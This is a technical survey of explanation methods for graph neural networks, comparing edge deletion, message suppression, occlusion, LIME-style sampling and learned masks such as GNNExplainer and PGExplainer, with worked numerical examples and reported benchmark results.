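The Integrated Gradients result is more solid, but it has limits. All the tasks are graph classification. The three GATv2 combinations all involve molecules, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the data. Di Mauro and colleagues added datasets and chose the logit as their main measure after discarding an earlier run, but before looking at the final results. A larger deletion area shows only that the output is sensitive to a particular operation, not that the ranking found the right explanation.

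They do not recommend one operation over the other, and the experiment probably could not have justified doing so. Deletion suits questions about relationships, such as how a model would classify a paper if it had never cited another, while suppression suits questions about the computation, such as whether information passed along the citation affected the result. Both can put the model in an unfamiliar state, since deletion can produce an impossible molecule and suppression can produce a combination of weights and messages that never occurred in training. They advise reporting the operation, output measure, class and unit with every fidelity score, and trying both operations when the question does not determine which to use.

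### Deleting a node

Deleting a node removes its features, its edges and every path that runs through it. For example, a two-layer model might run on the chain a–b–v, with each node adding its neighbours' values to its own at each layer. If the features are 4 for a, 1 for b and 2 for v, then after the first layer b holds 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 and v holds 1 + 2 = 3. After the second layer, v holds 3 + 7 = 10.

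Deleting a reduces v's value to 6, so a's score is 4. Deleting b leaves v on its own with a value of 2, so b's score is 8. But b's feature is only 1, and setting it to zero lowers v's value by just 2. The remaining 6 points come from other nodes, as a list of every two-step walk ending at v shows. These walks can stay at a node for a step, because each node keeps its own value in each layer.

| Walk | Contribution to v | Lost when b disappears? |
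|---|---|---|
| a → b → v | 4 | Yes |
| b → b → v | 1 | Yes |
| b → v → v | 1 | Yes |
| v → b → v | 2 | Yes |
| v → v → v | 2 | No |

The score of 8 for b includes all of a's contribution, which reaches v only through b. It also includes 2 points of v's own information, which went to b in the first layer and came back in the second. The scores of a and b add up to 12, more than the output of 10, because a's 4 points count towards both.

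A score of 8 for b is fair if the question is what removing b does to the graph. For example, if b is a power station on the only line to a town, removing it cuts off everything behind it. If the question is what b itself contributed, the answer is closer to 2. Schnake and colleagues made a similar point about node scores in general, that a single number cannot show whether a node matters by itself or because of its connections.

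They proposed scoring the walks instead. Their method distributes the output backwards through the layers, dividing each node's share among the nodes that sent it messages. In the chain, this yields exactly the contributions in the table. For a network without constant terms whose layers are piecewise linear, they showed that the output has an exact decomposition into groups of edges. Constant terms, which most trained networks have, can leave part of the prediction unassigned. The number of walks also grows quickly with the number of layers, so readers usually need some way to group them.

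That brings back the question of which walks belong to a group of nodes. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* notes that an earlier definition ignores every walk that steps outside the group, and proposes counting all walks that touch the group, discounted by a factor α between 0 and 1 according to how often they step outside. For the group of b and v in the chain, four walks stay inside and contribute 6. The walk from a steps outside once, so the group's score is 6 + 4α. With α = 0, the walk from a adds nothing to the score, and with α = 1, the group gets full credit for every walk that passes through it. For b alone, α = 1 gives 8, the same as deletion. Deletion always counts the walks that pass through a group in full, while α lets the analyst choose how much they count.

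Deletion changes the weights on the surviving messages too. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (2022) gives a formula that contains both effects. If the layers are linear, k layers of GCN-style propagation multiply the feature matrix X by the k-th power of a matrix S, which holds all the message weights. Deleting node i changes the node vectors, before any learned transformation, by

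Δ(−i) = [S(−i)ᵏ − Sᵏ] X

The power k accounts for walks of k steps, so walks through the deleted node disappear from the first term. S(−i) must also use the new degrees, which changes the weights along walks that did not involve the node's own features.

The weight changes can account for much of a deletion score. In *Fast Inference of Removal-Based Node Influence*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) deleted nodes one at a time from citation and Twitter networks, kept the trained model fixed, and added up the changes in all other nodes' predictions. They divided the effect of a deletion into three parts: the neighbours lose the node's message, the weights on their other messages change, and both effects spread to nodes further away.

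To avoid running the model once for every node, they built a fast approximation of the deletion scores and tested versions of it with some of these parts left out. One version used only the degrees of the nearby nodes, not the features or predictions. On a network of about 169,000 computer science papers, its estimates for a GCN had a correlation of 0.952 with the true deletion scores, so it could predict most of a paper's score without using the paper's content. A version based on the lost messages reached 0.899, and the full approximation reached 0.956.

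This did not hold on a smaller Twitter network, where the task was to predict political leaning. The version based on degrees reached only 0.625, compared with 0.951 for the version based on messages. Li and colleagues also measured influence on the whole network, where a paper with many neighbours can change more predictions. Degrees may matter less when the score concerns a single prediction.

For graph-level predictions, deleting a node also removes its vector from the readout, so a readout that averages the node vectors divides by a smaller number. Isolating the node, as *GraphSVX* does, keeps its vector in the average but still removes every path through it. Shapley values are also affected, because they average the effects of many such removals.

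### Masks that shrink messages

Message suppression leaves the weights on other messages unchanged but reduces the total amount of message passing. *NICE*, the 2026 paper that proposes replacing masking with noise, treats this reduction as a source of error. Luo and colleagues argue that when masking changes a prediction, part of the change may come from the messages being smaller rather than from the loss of their information.

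They define the message scale of a layer as the mean squared length of its messages. Let ρₑ be the mask value of edge e, and let ηₑ be the share of the total squared length that its message carries. After masking, the remaining fraction of the original scale is

masked scale / original scale ≤ 1 − Σ (1 − ρₑ²) ηₑ

Suppose a layer has ten messages of equal length, so each has a share of 0.1. Setting seven of them to zero leaves 1 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.3, or 30% of the original scale. If the mask halves those seven messages instead, each loses three quarters of its squared length, and 47.5% of the scale remains. The two sides are equal when the vectors entering the layer are fixed, as the proof assumes.

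Luo and colleagues call the accumulated loss over several layers "scale drift". They measure it by summing the logarithms of each layer's loss, and prove that this sum grows at least in proportion to the number of layers. If three layers each keep 30%, for example, the product of the three ratios is 0.027.

The theorem is less informative than it appears, because a sum of positive losses must grow with each added layer. It does not prove that third-layer messages are actually 97.3% smaller, since the learned transformations between layers can restore some of the size or reduce it further. Measurements on trained GCN and GIN models are better evidence. Masking reduced the message scale from the first layer on, and the gap persisted or widened in later layers. In these tests, Luo and colleagues masked everything outside the annotated correct explanation, so poorly chosen edges could not have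 caused the reduction.

Their alternative replaces part of each message with noise of the same length. For a message m, they draw a vector ε of equal length that points in a random direction, and send

√ρ m + √(1 − ρ) ε

With ρ = 1 the message is intact, and with ρ = 0 it is pure noise. The squared length is ρ|m|² + (1 − ρ)|m|² plus a term that depends on the angle between m and ε. That term averages to zero because all directions of ε are equally likely, so the expected squared length remains |m|².

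This guarantee applies to single messages, but a GIN sums the messages each node receives. Seven messages of length 1 add up to a vector of length 7 if they point in the same direction, but typically to one of length about √7, or 2.6, if their directions are random. Noise therefore still shrinks the sum a node receives if its neighbours were sending similar messages.

The full method, NICE, learns a value of ρ for each edge that restores as few messages as possible while keeping the original prediction stable over repeated draws of noise. It then scores each edge by how much restoring it helps along the path from pure noise to the learned values. Luo and colleagues compared NICE with nine other methods, including a random one, using a GIN model on eight molecular tasks where the correct bonds are known. Each method kept the top 30% of edges. NICE found 76.7% of the correct edges on average,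 compared with 68.1% for the best competitor.

NICE also ranked correct edges above incorrect ones better than its competitors did on all eight tasks, as measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Its average AUC was 84.0, and the best competitor's was 76.4. But on the task of detecting benzene rings, a competitor found 96.8% of the correct edges and NICE found 82.6%. NICE also differs from its competitors in its training objective and scoring step, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

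A more direct test keeps the same edges and replaces all the others with either zeros or noise. The table shows how far support for the original prediction fell when the kept edges were the ones annotated as correct.

| Task | Share of edges in the correct explanation | Fall with masking | Fall with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than four rings | 61% | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| A ring of more than six atoms | 46% | 0.36 | 0.14 |
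| Benzene ring | 13% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Mutagenicity | 4% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Fluorine and carbonyl group | 3% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Alkane chain and carbonyl group | 1% | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Noise helped a great deal on the two ring tasks and made little difference on the other four. When the kept edges were random, it did more damage than masking on all four. This may be because noise replaced at least 87% of the messages on those four tasks, but only about half on the ring tasks. Noise still kept the internal vector for the whole graph closer to the original in nearly every comparison, so it stabilises the computation more reliably than the prediction.

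Whether the loss of scale is an error is also debatable. The benchmark model is a GIN, for which suppressing messages gives the same output as deleting their edges. Silencing seven of ten messages shrinks the sums exactly as removing those seven edges would. A GIN that classifies BA-2Motifs graphs by counting neighbours relies on the size of those sums, so the smaller sums are part of the effect of removing the edges. Noise measures what the content of a message contributes when a message of the same length arrives either way. Luo and colleagues accept that it does not approximate the deletion of an edge.

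## Scoring parts one at a time or from random samples

Once an analyst has decided what removing an edge means, the simplest way to score the edge is occlusion, which He, Rafiey and colleagues write as

Occ(i, j) = f(G) − f(G without (i, j))

where f(G) is the output on the intact graph and (i, j) is the arc from node i to node j. The score of a node v has the same form: Occ(v) = f(G) − f(G without v).

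### One model run per edge

The software library GSNN implements one-at-a-time scoring for both edges and nodes. To score edges, it first runs the model with nothing masked. Then, for each edge, it runs the model with a mask that is zero at that edge and one everywhere else, and subtracts the result from the unmasked output. By default it processes 32 masks at a time, which saves time without reducing the total computation.

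Scoring every edge takes one run per edge plus one for the intact graph. A BA-2Motifs graph has about 25 edges, so it needs about 26 runs, or about twice as many if the analyst scores arcs. For a node-level prediction, only edges in the receptive field need a run, except that a GCN under structural deletion also needs runs for edges just outside it. In a two-layer GCN, a citation between a document two steps from the target and one three steps away carries no message that reaches the target within two layers. But deleting it lowers the degree of the nearer document, which changes the weight on a message that does reach the target.

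A positive score means that removing the edge lowers the output, and a negative score means that removing it raises the output. By default, GSNN averages the scores over all the inputs the user supplies together, so an edge that scores +0.5 on half of them and −0.5 on the other half gets an average score of zero.

The sign of a score can also depend on which output the analyst reads. Suppose a two-class model has logits of 5 for the predicted class and 3 for the other, and removing an edge changes them to 4 and 1. The predicted class's logit falls by 1, so the edge scores +1 on the logit. But the gap between the logits widens from 2 to 3, which raises the predicted class's probability from 0.88 to 0.95, so the edge scores −0.07 on probability. Di Mauro and colleagues also measured the margin, which with two classes is the gap between the logits. In that case, the margin always gives a single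 removal the same sign as probability does, but it doesn't compress changes near probabilities of 0 and 1.

On BA-2Motifs, Di Mauro and colleagues took GNNExplainer's rankings for a GCN and tested each one by both suppression and deletion. Suppression had the larger average effect on the logit, but deletion had the larger average effect on the probability. The logit is suited to measuring the evidence for one class, and the margin or probability to measuring the choice between classes.

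### Parts that back each other up, and parts that only work together

An element with a score near zero can still affect the prediction, although GSNN's documentation describes it as having no impact. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a molecule contains at least one nitro group and 0 otherwise. If a molecule has two nitro groups, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both score 1 − 1 = 0. Removing both would lower the output to 0. A bond whose removal shifts the output by 0.01 for some incidental reason would rank above both groups.

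The opposite happens when the model needs every part of a pattern. If it outputs 1 only when a ring of five edges is complete, removing any one edge lowers the output to 0. Each edge scores 1 and the scores add up to 5, although the output was only 1 to begin with. The ranking is right in this case, but the sizes are not shares of anything. (Shapley values would give each nitro group 0.5 and each ring edge 0.2.)

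Some apparent redundancy comes from scoring groups by the change in probability instead of the change in logit. Suppose a model's logit is −3 without either group and each group adds 5. With both groups, the logit is 7 and the probability is 0.999. Removing one group leaves a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88, so each group scores only 0.12 on probability. On the logit, each scores 5, and together they account for the whole effect of 10. Switching to the logit doesn't help with the first nitro model, where the redundancy is real because a second group has no effect once one is present.

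Molecules combine both problems, because a functional group needs several atoms at once and can occur more than once. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, built 14 GNNs that make this logic explicit. They set the weights by hand so that each model detects one chemical motif, and the models made no errors on millions of real molecules. One version of the readout is

output = ReLU(1 − Πᵥ ReLU(1 − Πⱼ xᵥⱼ))

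where xᵥⱼ is feature j of node v after the last layer, Π means a product, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The inner product is positive only if all of a node's features are active, which is a logical AND. The outer product turns this into an OR over nodes, so one fully active node is enough.

Zeroing an atom's features in these models has the same effect as removing the atom, so the scores that occlusion would give follow from the design. If a molecule contains the motif exactly once, every atom in the motif scores 1 and every other atom scores 0, a perfect ranking. If it contains two separate copies, every atom scores 0. Matuszek and colleagues found a related problem with gradients, which reach only one of the copies when the readout takes a maximum over nodes.

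Removing a whole group at once avoids the inflated total if the analyst knows which groups to try. *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* (2026) uses one such method, Substructure Mask Explanation, which compares the prediction before and after masking a functional group. It applies the mask at the readout, after message passing. By then the other atoms have received messages from the group, so the score omits whatever the group contributed through them. Two interchangeable groups would still each score zero unless the analyst masked them together.

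### LIME on edges

Removing several parts at random, as LIME does, sometimes removes both nitro groups in the same sample. The fitted linear model can then give them weight. How much weight they get depends on how often the analyst removes parts.

Suppose each part is kept with probability q, independently of the others, and the analyst fits an ordinary linear model to many samples. The weight on a part is then the average output with the part minus the average output without it. The output is always 1 when a given one of the two nitro groups is present. When that group is absent, the output is 1 only if the other is present, so the group's weight is 1 − q. The output is 0 when any of the five ring edges is missing. When a given edge is present, the output is 1 only if the other four are too, so the edge's weight is q⁴.

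| Method | Each of two interchangeable groups | Each edge of a five-edge ring |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| Linear fit, removing 10% of parts | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Linear fit, removing 50% of parts | 0.50 | 0.06 |

Removing parts rarely gives almost the same scores as occlusion. Removing them often reveals the backup group but almost never leaves the ring intact, and a penalty that favours few nonzero weights may then set the ring's weights to zero. No single removal rate works well for both patterns. Giving more weight to samples close to the original has much the same effect as removing fewer parts.

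Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki (2021), in *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, applied LIME to edges with one change. Instead of switching an edge fully on or off, they multiply the information passing along it by a weight between 0 and 1, which is a partial form of message suppression. The procedure has three steps:

1. Make m altered copies of the graph, changing each edge with probability p, and list the n edge weights of copy k in a vector xₖ. An untouched edge has a weight of 1.
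2. Run the model on each copy and record the output yₖ.
3. Fit a linear model g that predicts yₖ from xₖ, and use its coefficients as the edge scores.

The fit minimises

Σₖ exp(−(n − |xₖ|)² / σ²) (g(xₖ) − yₖ)² + λ|w|

Here |xₖ| is the sum of the edge weights in copy k, so n − |xₖ| is the total amount removed. The exponential makes heavily altered copies count for less, at a rate that σ controls. In the last term, |w| is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ sets how strongly the fit pushes small ones to zero.

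Kasanishi and colleagues compared this method with several others, including GNNExplainer and simply removing one edge at a time. The first two rows of the table show the share of the correct edges that each method ranked at the top. For the other rows, they removed the five top-ranked edges in turn and measured the area under the curve of the fall in output.

| Test | LIME | One-by-one removal | GNNExplainer | Random |
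|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene rings in molecules | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Houses in BA-Shapes | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Cora (citations) | 2.13 | 2.14 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Coauthor (joint papers) | 1.55 | 1.59 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Amazon (joint purchases) | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0 |

They concluded that LIME was the best method overall. On real data, an image method with one small change beat a method designed for graphs, so some things do carry over from images. One-by-one removal, the direct counterpart of the grey square, did about as well.

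The narrow wins for removal in the last three rows mean little, because that test measures nearly the same quantity that removal uses to rank the edges. LIME was faster there, averaging 0.98 seconds on Cora and 79.3 on Amazon, compared with 3.63 and 704.6 for removal, whose running time grows with the number of edges.

LIME did worse on BA-Shapes, a random graph of 300 nodes with 80 attached houses, where the task is to predict each node's position in a house. Kasanishi and colleagues suggest that scaling messages has little effect there because the nodes have no features, so the messages carry no meaningful information. Part of the reason may also be that their removal method deletes the edge, which in a GCN changes the weights on other messages, while their version of LIME only shrinks the edge's own message. In the benzene test the model adds up unweighted messages, so deleting an edge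 has the same effect as suppressing its message, and LIME's lead there must come from the sampling and the fit.

### What counts as a nearby graph

LIME is meant to describe the model near one input, so it needs a measure of closeness. For a picture, the number of covered superpixels is a reasonable measure. The edge-level version uses the amount of edge weight removed, regardless of where the edges are in the graph.

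Suppose the target node has a single neighbour. One altered copy of the graph loses only the edge between the two, which cuts the target off from the rest of the graph. Another copy loses four edges at the far end of the target's receptive field. With σ = 2, the first copy has a weight of exp(−1/4) = 0.78 in the fit and the second has a weight of exp(−16/4) = 0.02, so the copy that isolates the target counts as much closer to the original graph.

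Ji, Wang and Wu (2020) note in *Perturb More, Trap More* that if the sampling removes edges at random at a high rate, a target with only one neighbour often loses it, and the explanation may overlook the most informative node in the graph. Copies where the target is isolated also don't help to score the other edges, since changing those edges has no effect there. To avoid this, Ji and colleagues kept all the edges at the target fixed for two datasets built from trees, but edges that never change can't be scored.

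They also proposed a different measure of closeness, called perturbation energy. It depends on how much the set of nodes reachable from the target changes at each distance, with more weight on changes close to the target. With three layers, the weights on one, two and three hops are 0.48, 0.29 and 0.23. A similar term measures changes to node features. Each altered graph's weight in the fit is proportional to the inverse of its energy.

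The idea is sensible, but the experiments hardly test it. The energy formula passes each difference through exp(−c²/δ²), where c is a cosine measure comparing two vectors. Ji and colleagues set δ to 25. Since c² can't exceed 4 even if c is a cosine distance, the result always lies between 0.99 and 1. The closest and most distant samples therefore get almost equal weight.

Their method found more of the correct nodes than GNNExplainer on four synthetic datasets, but on three of them the lead was only 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points. The largest lead was on a tree with attached grids, where their method found 86.5% and GNNExplainer found 76.3%. Random selection found 74.6% on the same dataset, because the neighbourhoods are so small that most of their nodes are correct. A greedy baseline that masked edges one by one found 75.5%.

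### Replacing the linear model

Two other methods from 2020 also fit a simple model to the GNN's behaviour, but they use a nonlinear one. Both are now standard baselines, though they explain quite different things.

*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) identifies which node features matter for the prediction about one node. Its samples are the real nodes within a few hops of the target, each with its own features and the model's prediction for it. Despite its name, the method doesn't alter the graph. It looks for features that vary with the predictions. In a citation graph, for example, if nearby papers that contain the word "neural" get one label and those without it get another, the word receives a high score.

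To allow for nonlinear relationships, GraphLIME compares nodes in pairs. A matrix L records how similar the predictions are for each pair, and a matrix K⁽ᵏ⁾ records how similar the two nodes are in feature k. After centring and rescaling these matrices, the method chooses weights βₖ ≥ 0 that minimise

½ ‖L − Σₖ βₖ K⁽ᵏ⁾‖² + ρ Σₖ βₖ

The features with large weights form the explanation. This procedure is called HSIC Lasso, after the measure of statistical dependence it uses. If two features carry the same information, the procedure tends to keep one and give the other a weight of zero, so a feature missing from the explanation may still be relevant.

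Huang and colleagues added ten meaningless features to each document in Cora and another citation network. Ordinary LIME typically included one to four of them in its explanations, while GraphLIME and GNNExplainer included almost none. Filtering out noise is useful, but an association between a feature and the predictions across neighbouring nodes is weaker evidence that the model uses the feature than a change in the prediction when the input is altered. Linked papers tend to share both vocabulary and topic, so a word can vary with the predictions even if the model ignores it.

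GraphLIME also ignores the graph's connections, though Huang and colleagues planned to include them in later work. On BA-Shapes it would have nothing to select. *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (2023) extended the approach to nodes. According to *QGraphLIME* (2025), this extension does alter copies of the graph, then applies HSIC Lasso to them to select nodes, edges or connected groups of them.

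Vu and Thai (2020), in *PGM-Explainer*, object to all additive explanations, which give each part a number and treat the total as the sum of those numbers. A GNN combines its inputs nonlinearly, so one part may matter only when another is present. They instead fit a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and arrows with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable.

The method picks nodes at random and replaces their features with the average over all nodes. For a node-level task, it records whether each node in the target's receptive field had its features changed and whether the model's prediction for that node changed significantly. After several hundred to a few thousand rounds, it drops the nodes that show no statistical dependence on the target, directly or through one other node, and searches for the probabilistic network that best fits the remaining records. In one example,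 this network gives the target's predicted role a probability of 47.2%, which rises to 65.8% given the record for one neighbour.

Vu and Thai designed one synthetic dataset so that no single neighbour determines a node's role. On this dataset, PGM-Explainer found 95.3% of the correct nodes, compared with 74.1% for a version of SHAP and 61.2% for GNNExplainer. On the first of their datasets, the figures were 96.5%, 94.7% and 92.5%. These results support modelling parts jointly, but the accuracy figures measure only which nodes appear in the explanation, not whether the conditional probabilities are right.

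Replacing features with their average does nothing if all nodes have the same features, so such graphs need one of the other replacement schemes that Vu and Thai implemented. The method's yes-or-no record also loses the size and direction of each change. The step that drops nodes tests each one separately for dependence on the outcome, so it can miss nodes that matter only in combination. Suppose the prediction changes when exactly one of two nodes is altered, but not when both or neither are. If each is altered half the time, neither node alone shows any dependence, and the method drops both. The method's guarantees assume this case does not occur.

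### Plain occlusion in recent comparisons

Most of these results date from 2020 and 2021. In newer benchmarks, Matuszek and colleagues tested seven explanation methods on their hand-built models, and *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares eight on node classification. Neither includes plain occlusion, the simplest method, so neither can show whether the more elaborate methods improve on it.

He, Rafiey and colleagues included occlusion in their 2025 experiments on synthetic graphs and eight real datasets. They measured how similar the scores from different methods were, not how often each method found the right edges. They also analyzed EiG-Search, a 2024 edge-selection method by Lu and colleagues that first scores each edge and then uses the scores to search for an important subgraph. They proved that these scores are exactly the occlusion scores when the graph is unweighted and the baseline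 is zero. EiG-Search therefore begins its search with the same zeros that occlusion gives two interchangeable nitro groups.

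## Learning a mask over edges

An analyst can avoid the zero scores that occlusion gives interchangeable parts by searching for a set of edges that supports the prediction by itself. The direct method is to run the model on every subset of edges, but a BA-2Motifs graph with 25 edges has about 33.6 million subsets, and each extra edge doubles the number.

Mask methods give each edge a weight between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Because the weights can take any value in between, the output changes smoothly with them. One backward pass gives the gradient of the output with respect to every weight, so gradient descent can adjust all the weights together. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes the procedure that many of these methods share: start with some mask, reduce a loss that combines the prediction error with a constraint on the mask, and keep the k edges with the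 highest weights.

### GNNExplainer step by step

For a node-level prediction, GNNExplainer starts with the target's receptive field. Leaving node features aside, Ying and colleagues state the aim as finding the subgraph S that maximises

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = S)

MI stands for mutual information, and H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the label Y. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 1 bit, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.47 bits. The first term doesn't depend on S, so the task is to find a small subgraph on which the model is as certain as possible. (The name is loose, because mutual information proper averages over many possible subgraphs, while this formula uses one.)

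Entropy has a drawback here. It is low whenever the model is confident, even if it is confident in a different class from the one it originally predicted. The version that Ying and colleagues actually minimise therefore names the class:

loss = −log P(y | A ⊙ σ(M), X)

Here y is the class the model predicts from the original graph, and M holds one adjustable number per edge. The sigmoid function σ maps each number to a weight between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies these weights by the corresponding entries of the adjacency matrix A. The cross-entropy loss is 0.11 if the model gives y a probability of 0.9 on the masked graph, and 2.30 if it gives y a probability of 0.1. The formula applies the weights before a GCN computes its degrees, whereas PyTorch Geometric applies its masks to the finished messages.

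Ying and colleagues interpret each weight as the probability that the edge belongs to a random subgraph. They compute the loss once, on the average graph, although ideally one would average the loss over many such subgraphs. They justify this shortcut with Jensen's inequality, which requires a convex loss, and acknowledge that neural networks don't meet this condition. Even if the loss were convex, the shortcut would give a lower bound on the average loss, not the upper bound they describe, and reducing a lower bound need not reduce the average. The case for the shortcut therefore rests on their experiments, in which it usually led to good explanations.

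Without further terms, the loss would give no reason to drop an edge that does neither good nor harm. Common implementations add two penalties, where w is the weight of an edge and |E| is the number of edges:

α Σ w + (β / |E|) Σ [−w log w − (1 − w) log(1 − w)]

The first penalty grows with the size of the mask. With α = 0.005, the value Ying and colleagues used, an edge has to lower the cross-entropy by more than 0.005 to be worth keeping. If the class probability is 0.90, the edge has to raise it by about half a percentage point. The second penalty is the entropy of the mask. An edge contributes 0.69 to the sum at a weight of 0.5 but only 0.06 at 0.99, so the penalty favours weights near 0 or 1.

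The procedure is then:

1. Give every edge a starting weight, on average 0.5.
2. Run the model on the weighted graph and compute the loss with its penalties.
3. Move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the total.
4. Repeat 100 to 300 times, without changing the model's own parameters.
5. Find the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least the desired size, and discard the edges below it. For a node-level prediction, keep the connected piece that contains the target. For a graph-level prediction, keep the largest piece.

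The user has to choose the size of the explanation. On synthetic data, Ying and colleagues set it to the size of the correct explanation, which a user with real data doesn't know. On real data, they set it to 10. Keeping only the largest connected piece also rules out explanations with two separate parts, such as the two nitro groups of p-dinitrobenzene.

A second mask can select node features. It replaces the unselected features with random draws from the data, because replacing them with zero would make an important feature look irrelevant whenever its value was already close to zero.

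On synthetic graphs with planted patterns, GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average than two baselines, the gradient of the loss and the attention weights of a GAT. On the hardest dataset, it was 43.0% more accurate. Ying and colleagues didn't compare it with occlusion.

### One network for many graphs

GNNExplainer repeats its optimisation for every prediction. PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues introduced in the same paper as BA-2Motifs, trains one small neural network to produce the masks for all graphs. The network scores each edge using the final vectors of the two nodes it joins. For node-level predictions, it also uses the target node's vector, since the same edge may matter for one node and not for another.

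During training, PGExplainer samples masks from these scores, runs the GNN on the masked graphs, and adjusts the small network until the predictions match the original ones across the training set. It uses the same size and entropy penalties as GNNExplainer. Explaining a new graph then takes only one pass through the trained network. Luo, Cheng and colleagues found this up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, not counting the time spent training PGExplainer. It also ranked edges better on all six of their datasets, with a relative gain in AUC of up to 24.7%.

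Because PGExplainer scores all edges with one shared network, two edges whose end nodes have the same vectors must receive the same score in a graph-level task. PGExplainer therefore can't keep one of two identical nitro groups and drop the other, while GNNExplainer can. In the mutagenic molecule that Luo, Cheng and colleagues illustrate, PGExplainer highlighted both nitro groups, and GNNExplainer highlighted the carbon rings and part of one group.

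GraphMask, the method of Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, also trains a shared network, but gives each edge a separate gate z in every layer. The masked message is

z m + (1 − z) b

where m is the original message and b is a replacement learned for that layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose a replacement over plain removal because a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when most of them disappear. Many edges may matter only because they keep the number of messages at its usual level. With a replacement, an edge can lose its content and still count as a neighbour. Training keeps as few edges as possible while holding the change in the output below a set tolerance.

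Separate gates for each layer can show in which layers the model uses an edge, which a single mask over the input graph cannot. In a question-answering model with three layers, one type of edge made up 73.5% of the graph, but GraphMask kept these edges only in the first layer.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also identified a weakness, which they call hindsight bias, in fitting a mask to one prediction at a time. In their test, a model decides whether a node has more edges of one colour than another, for example more black edges than blue. The model has to count both colours, so they treated all black and blue edges as the correct explanation.

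| Method | Share of selected edges that are correct (%) | Share of correct edges found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search for the smallest set | 100.0 | 16.7 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 |
| GraphMask, gates fitted to each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 |
| GraphMask, shared network | 98.8 | 100.0 |

The first two methods kept a single black edge. This satisfies GNNExplainer's objective, since one black edge outnumbers zero blue ones and so preserves the prediction, but it poorly describes how the model reached its answer on the full graph. The shared network avoids the problem because it sets each gate from the message and the vectors of the two nodes at that layer. Without access to the final prediction, it cannot learn that one particular black edge would have been enough.

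### The fewest deletions that change the prediction

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) looks for the smallest set of edges whose deletion changes a node's predicted class. This set can differ greatly from one that preserves the prediction. If a classifier distinguishes houses from rings, preserving the prediction "house" may take all six edges, but deleting the beam alone leaves a ring. If either of two nitro groups is enough for the prediction, the smallest counterfactual has to break both.

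The method minimises

−[prediction unchanged] × (−log P(y)) + β × (number of edges deleted)

The bracket is 1 while the model predicts the original class y, and 0 otherwise. While it is 1, the first term pushes the probability of y down. Once the prediction changes, this term switches off, and the second term pulls deleted edges back into the graph. If the original prediction returns, the first term switches back on. In every iteration, the method rounds each weight to 0 or 1, recomputes the degrees, and runs the original GNN on the resulting graph. It saves the smallest set of deletions found so far that changes the prediction, so the user doesn't have to choose a size in advance.

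On three synthetic datasets, Lucic and colleagues found counterfactuals for most nodes by removing fewer than three edges on average. The counterfactuals were at least 94% accurate when compared with the planted patterns. This comparison, which most real data don't allow, matters because adversarial attacks also look for small changes that alter a prediction. A deletion can succeed by exploiting a quirk of the model unrelated to the pattern.

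### Half an edge

In an unweighted graph, an edge is either present or absent, and the GNN was trained only on such graphs. A mask that gives an edge a weight of 0.5 therefore produces an input unlike any in the training data. The GNN's output on that input may not resemble its output with the edge or without it.

Suppose a model adds up the evidence from two nitro groups and caps the total at 1, so either group is enough. A mask that gives both groups a weight of 0.5 produces 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so it appears to preserve the prediction perfectly. But keeping each group independently with probability 0.5 would produce an output of 1 in only three out of four cases, an average of 0.75. If only groups with mask weights above 0.5 are kept, both disappear and the output drops to 0.

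Small weights are also a problem because, as Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out, any nonzero value can leak information, since later layers may amplify a faint message. A low weight in a soft mask therefore doesn't prove that the model can do without the edge. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks*, Veglianti, Antonelli and Tolomei (2026) found that a soft mask sometimes changed the prediction, but the change disappeared once they converted the mask to zeros and ones.

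GNNExplainer addresses this with an entropy penalty. In the nitro example, moving from weights of 0.5 and 0.5 to weights of 1 and 0 keeps the output at 1 and the total weight at 1, while the penalty falls to zero. The final mask is then a real graph. But weights of 0 and 1 would give the same loss, so the random starting weights determine which group the mask keeps. Ties like this may be one reason why Di Mauro and colleagues got such different rankings from repeated runs of GNNExplainer.

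The penalty can also reinforce early mistakes. He, Rafiey and colleagues calculated that the penalty has zero slope at a weight of 0.5 and pushes the weight further in whichever direction it first moves. If an edge's weight falls in the first few steps, while the other weights are still unsettled, it may never recover.

PGExplainer instead samples weights that are already close to 0 or 1. For an edge with score s, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

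w = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + s) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how close the weights are to 0 or 1. With s = 1, a draw of u = 0.2 gives a weight of 0.40 at τ = 1 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1. A draw of u = 0.5 gives 0.73 and more than 0.999 at the same two temperatures. For this score, the weight exceeds one half in 73% of draws at any temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the slope nearly flat for most draws, so a very low temperature leaves little gradient signal for learning the scores. GraphMask uses a related distribution, Hard Concrete, which also produces weights of exactly 0 and 1. Yuan and colleagues classify both schemes as approximations of discrete masks.

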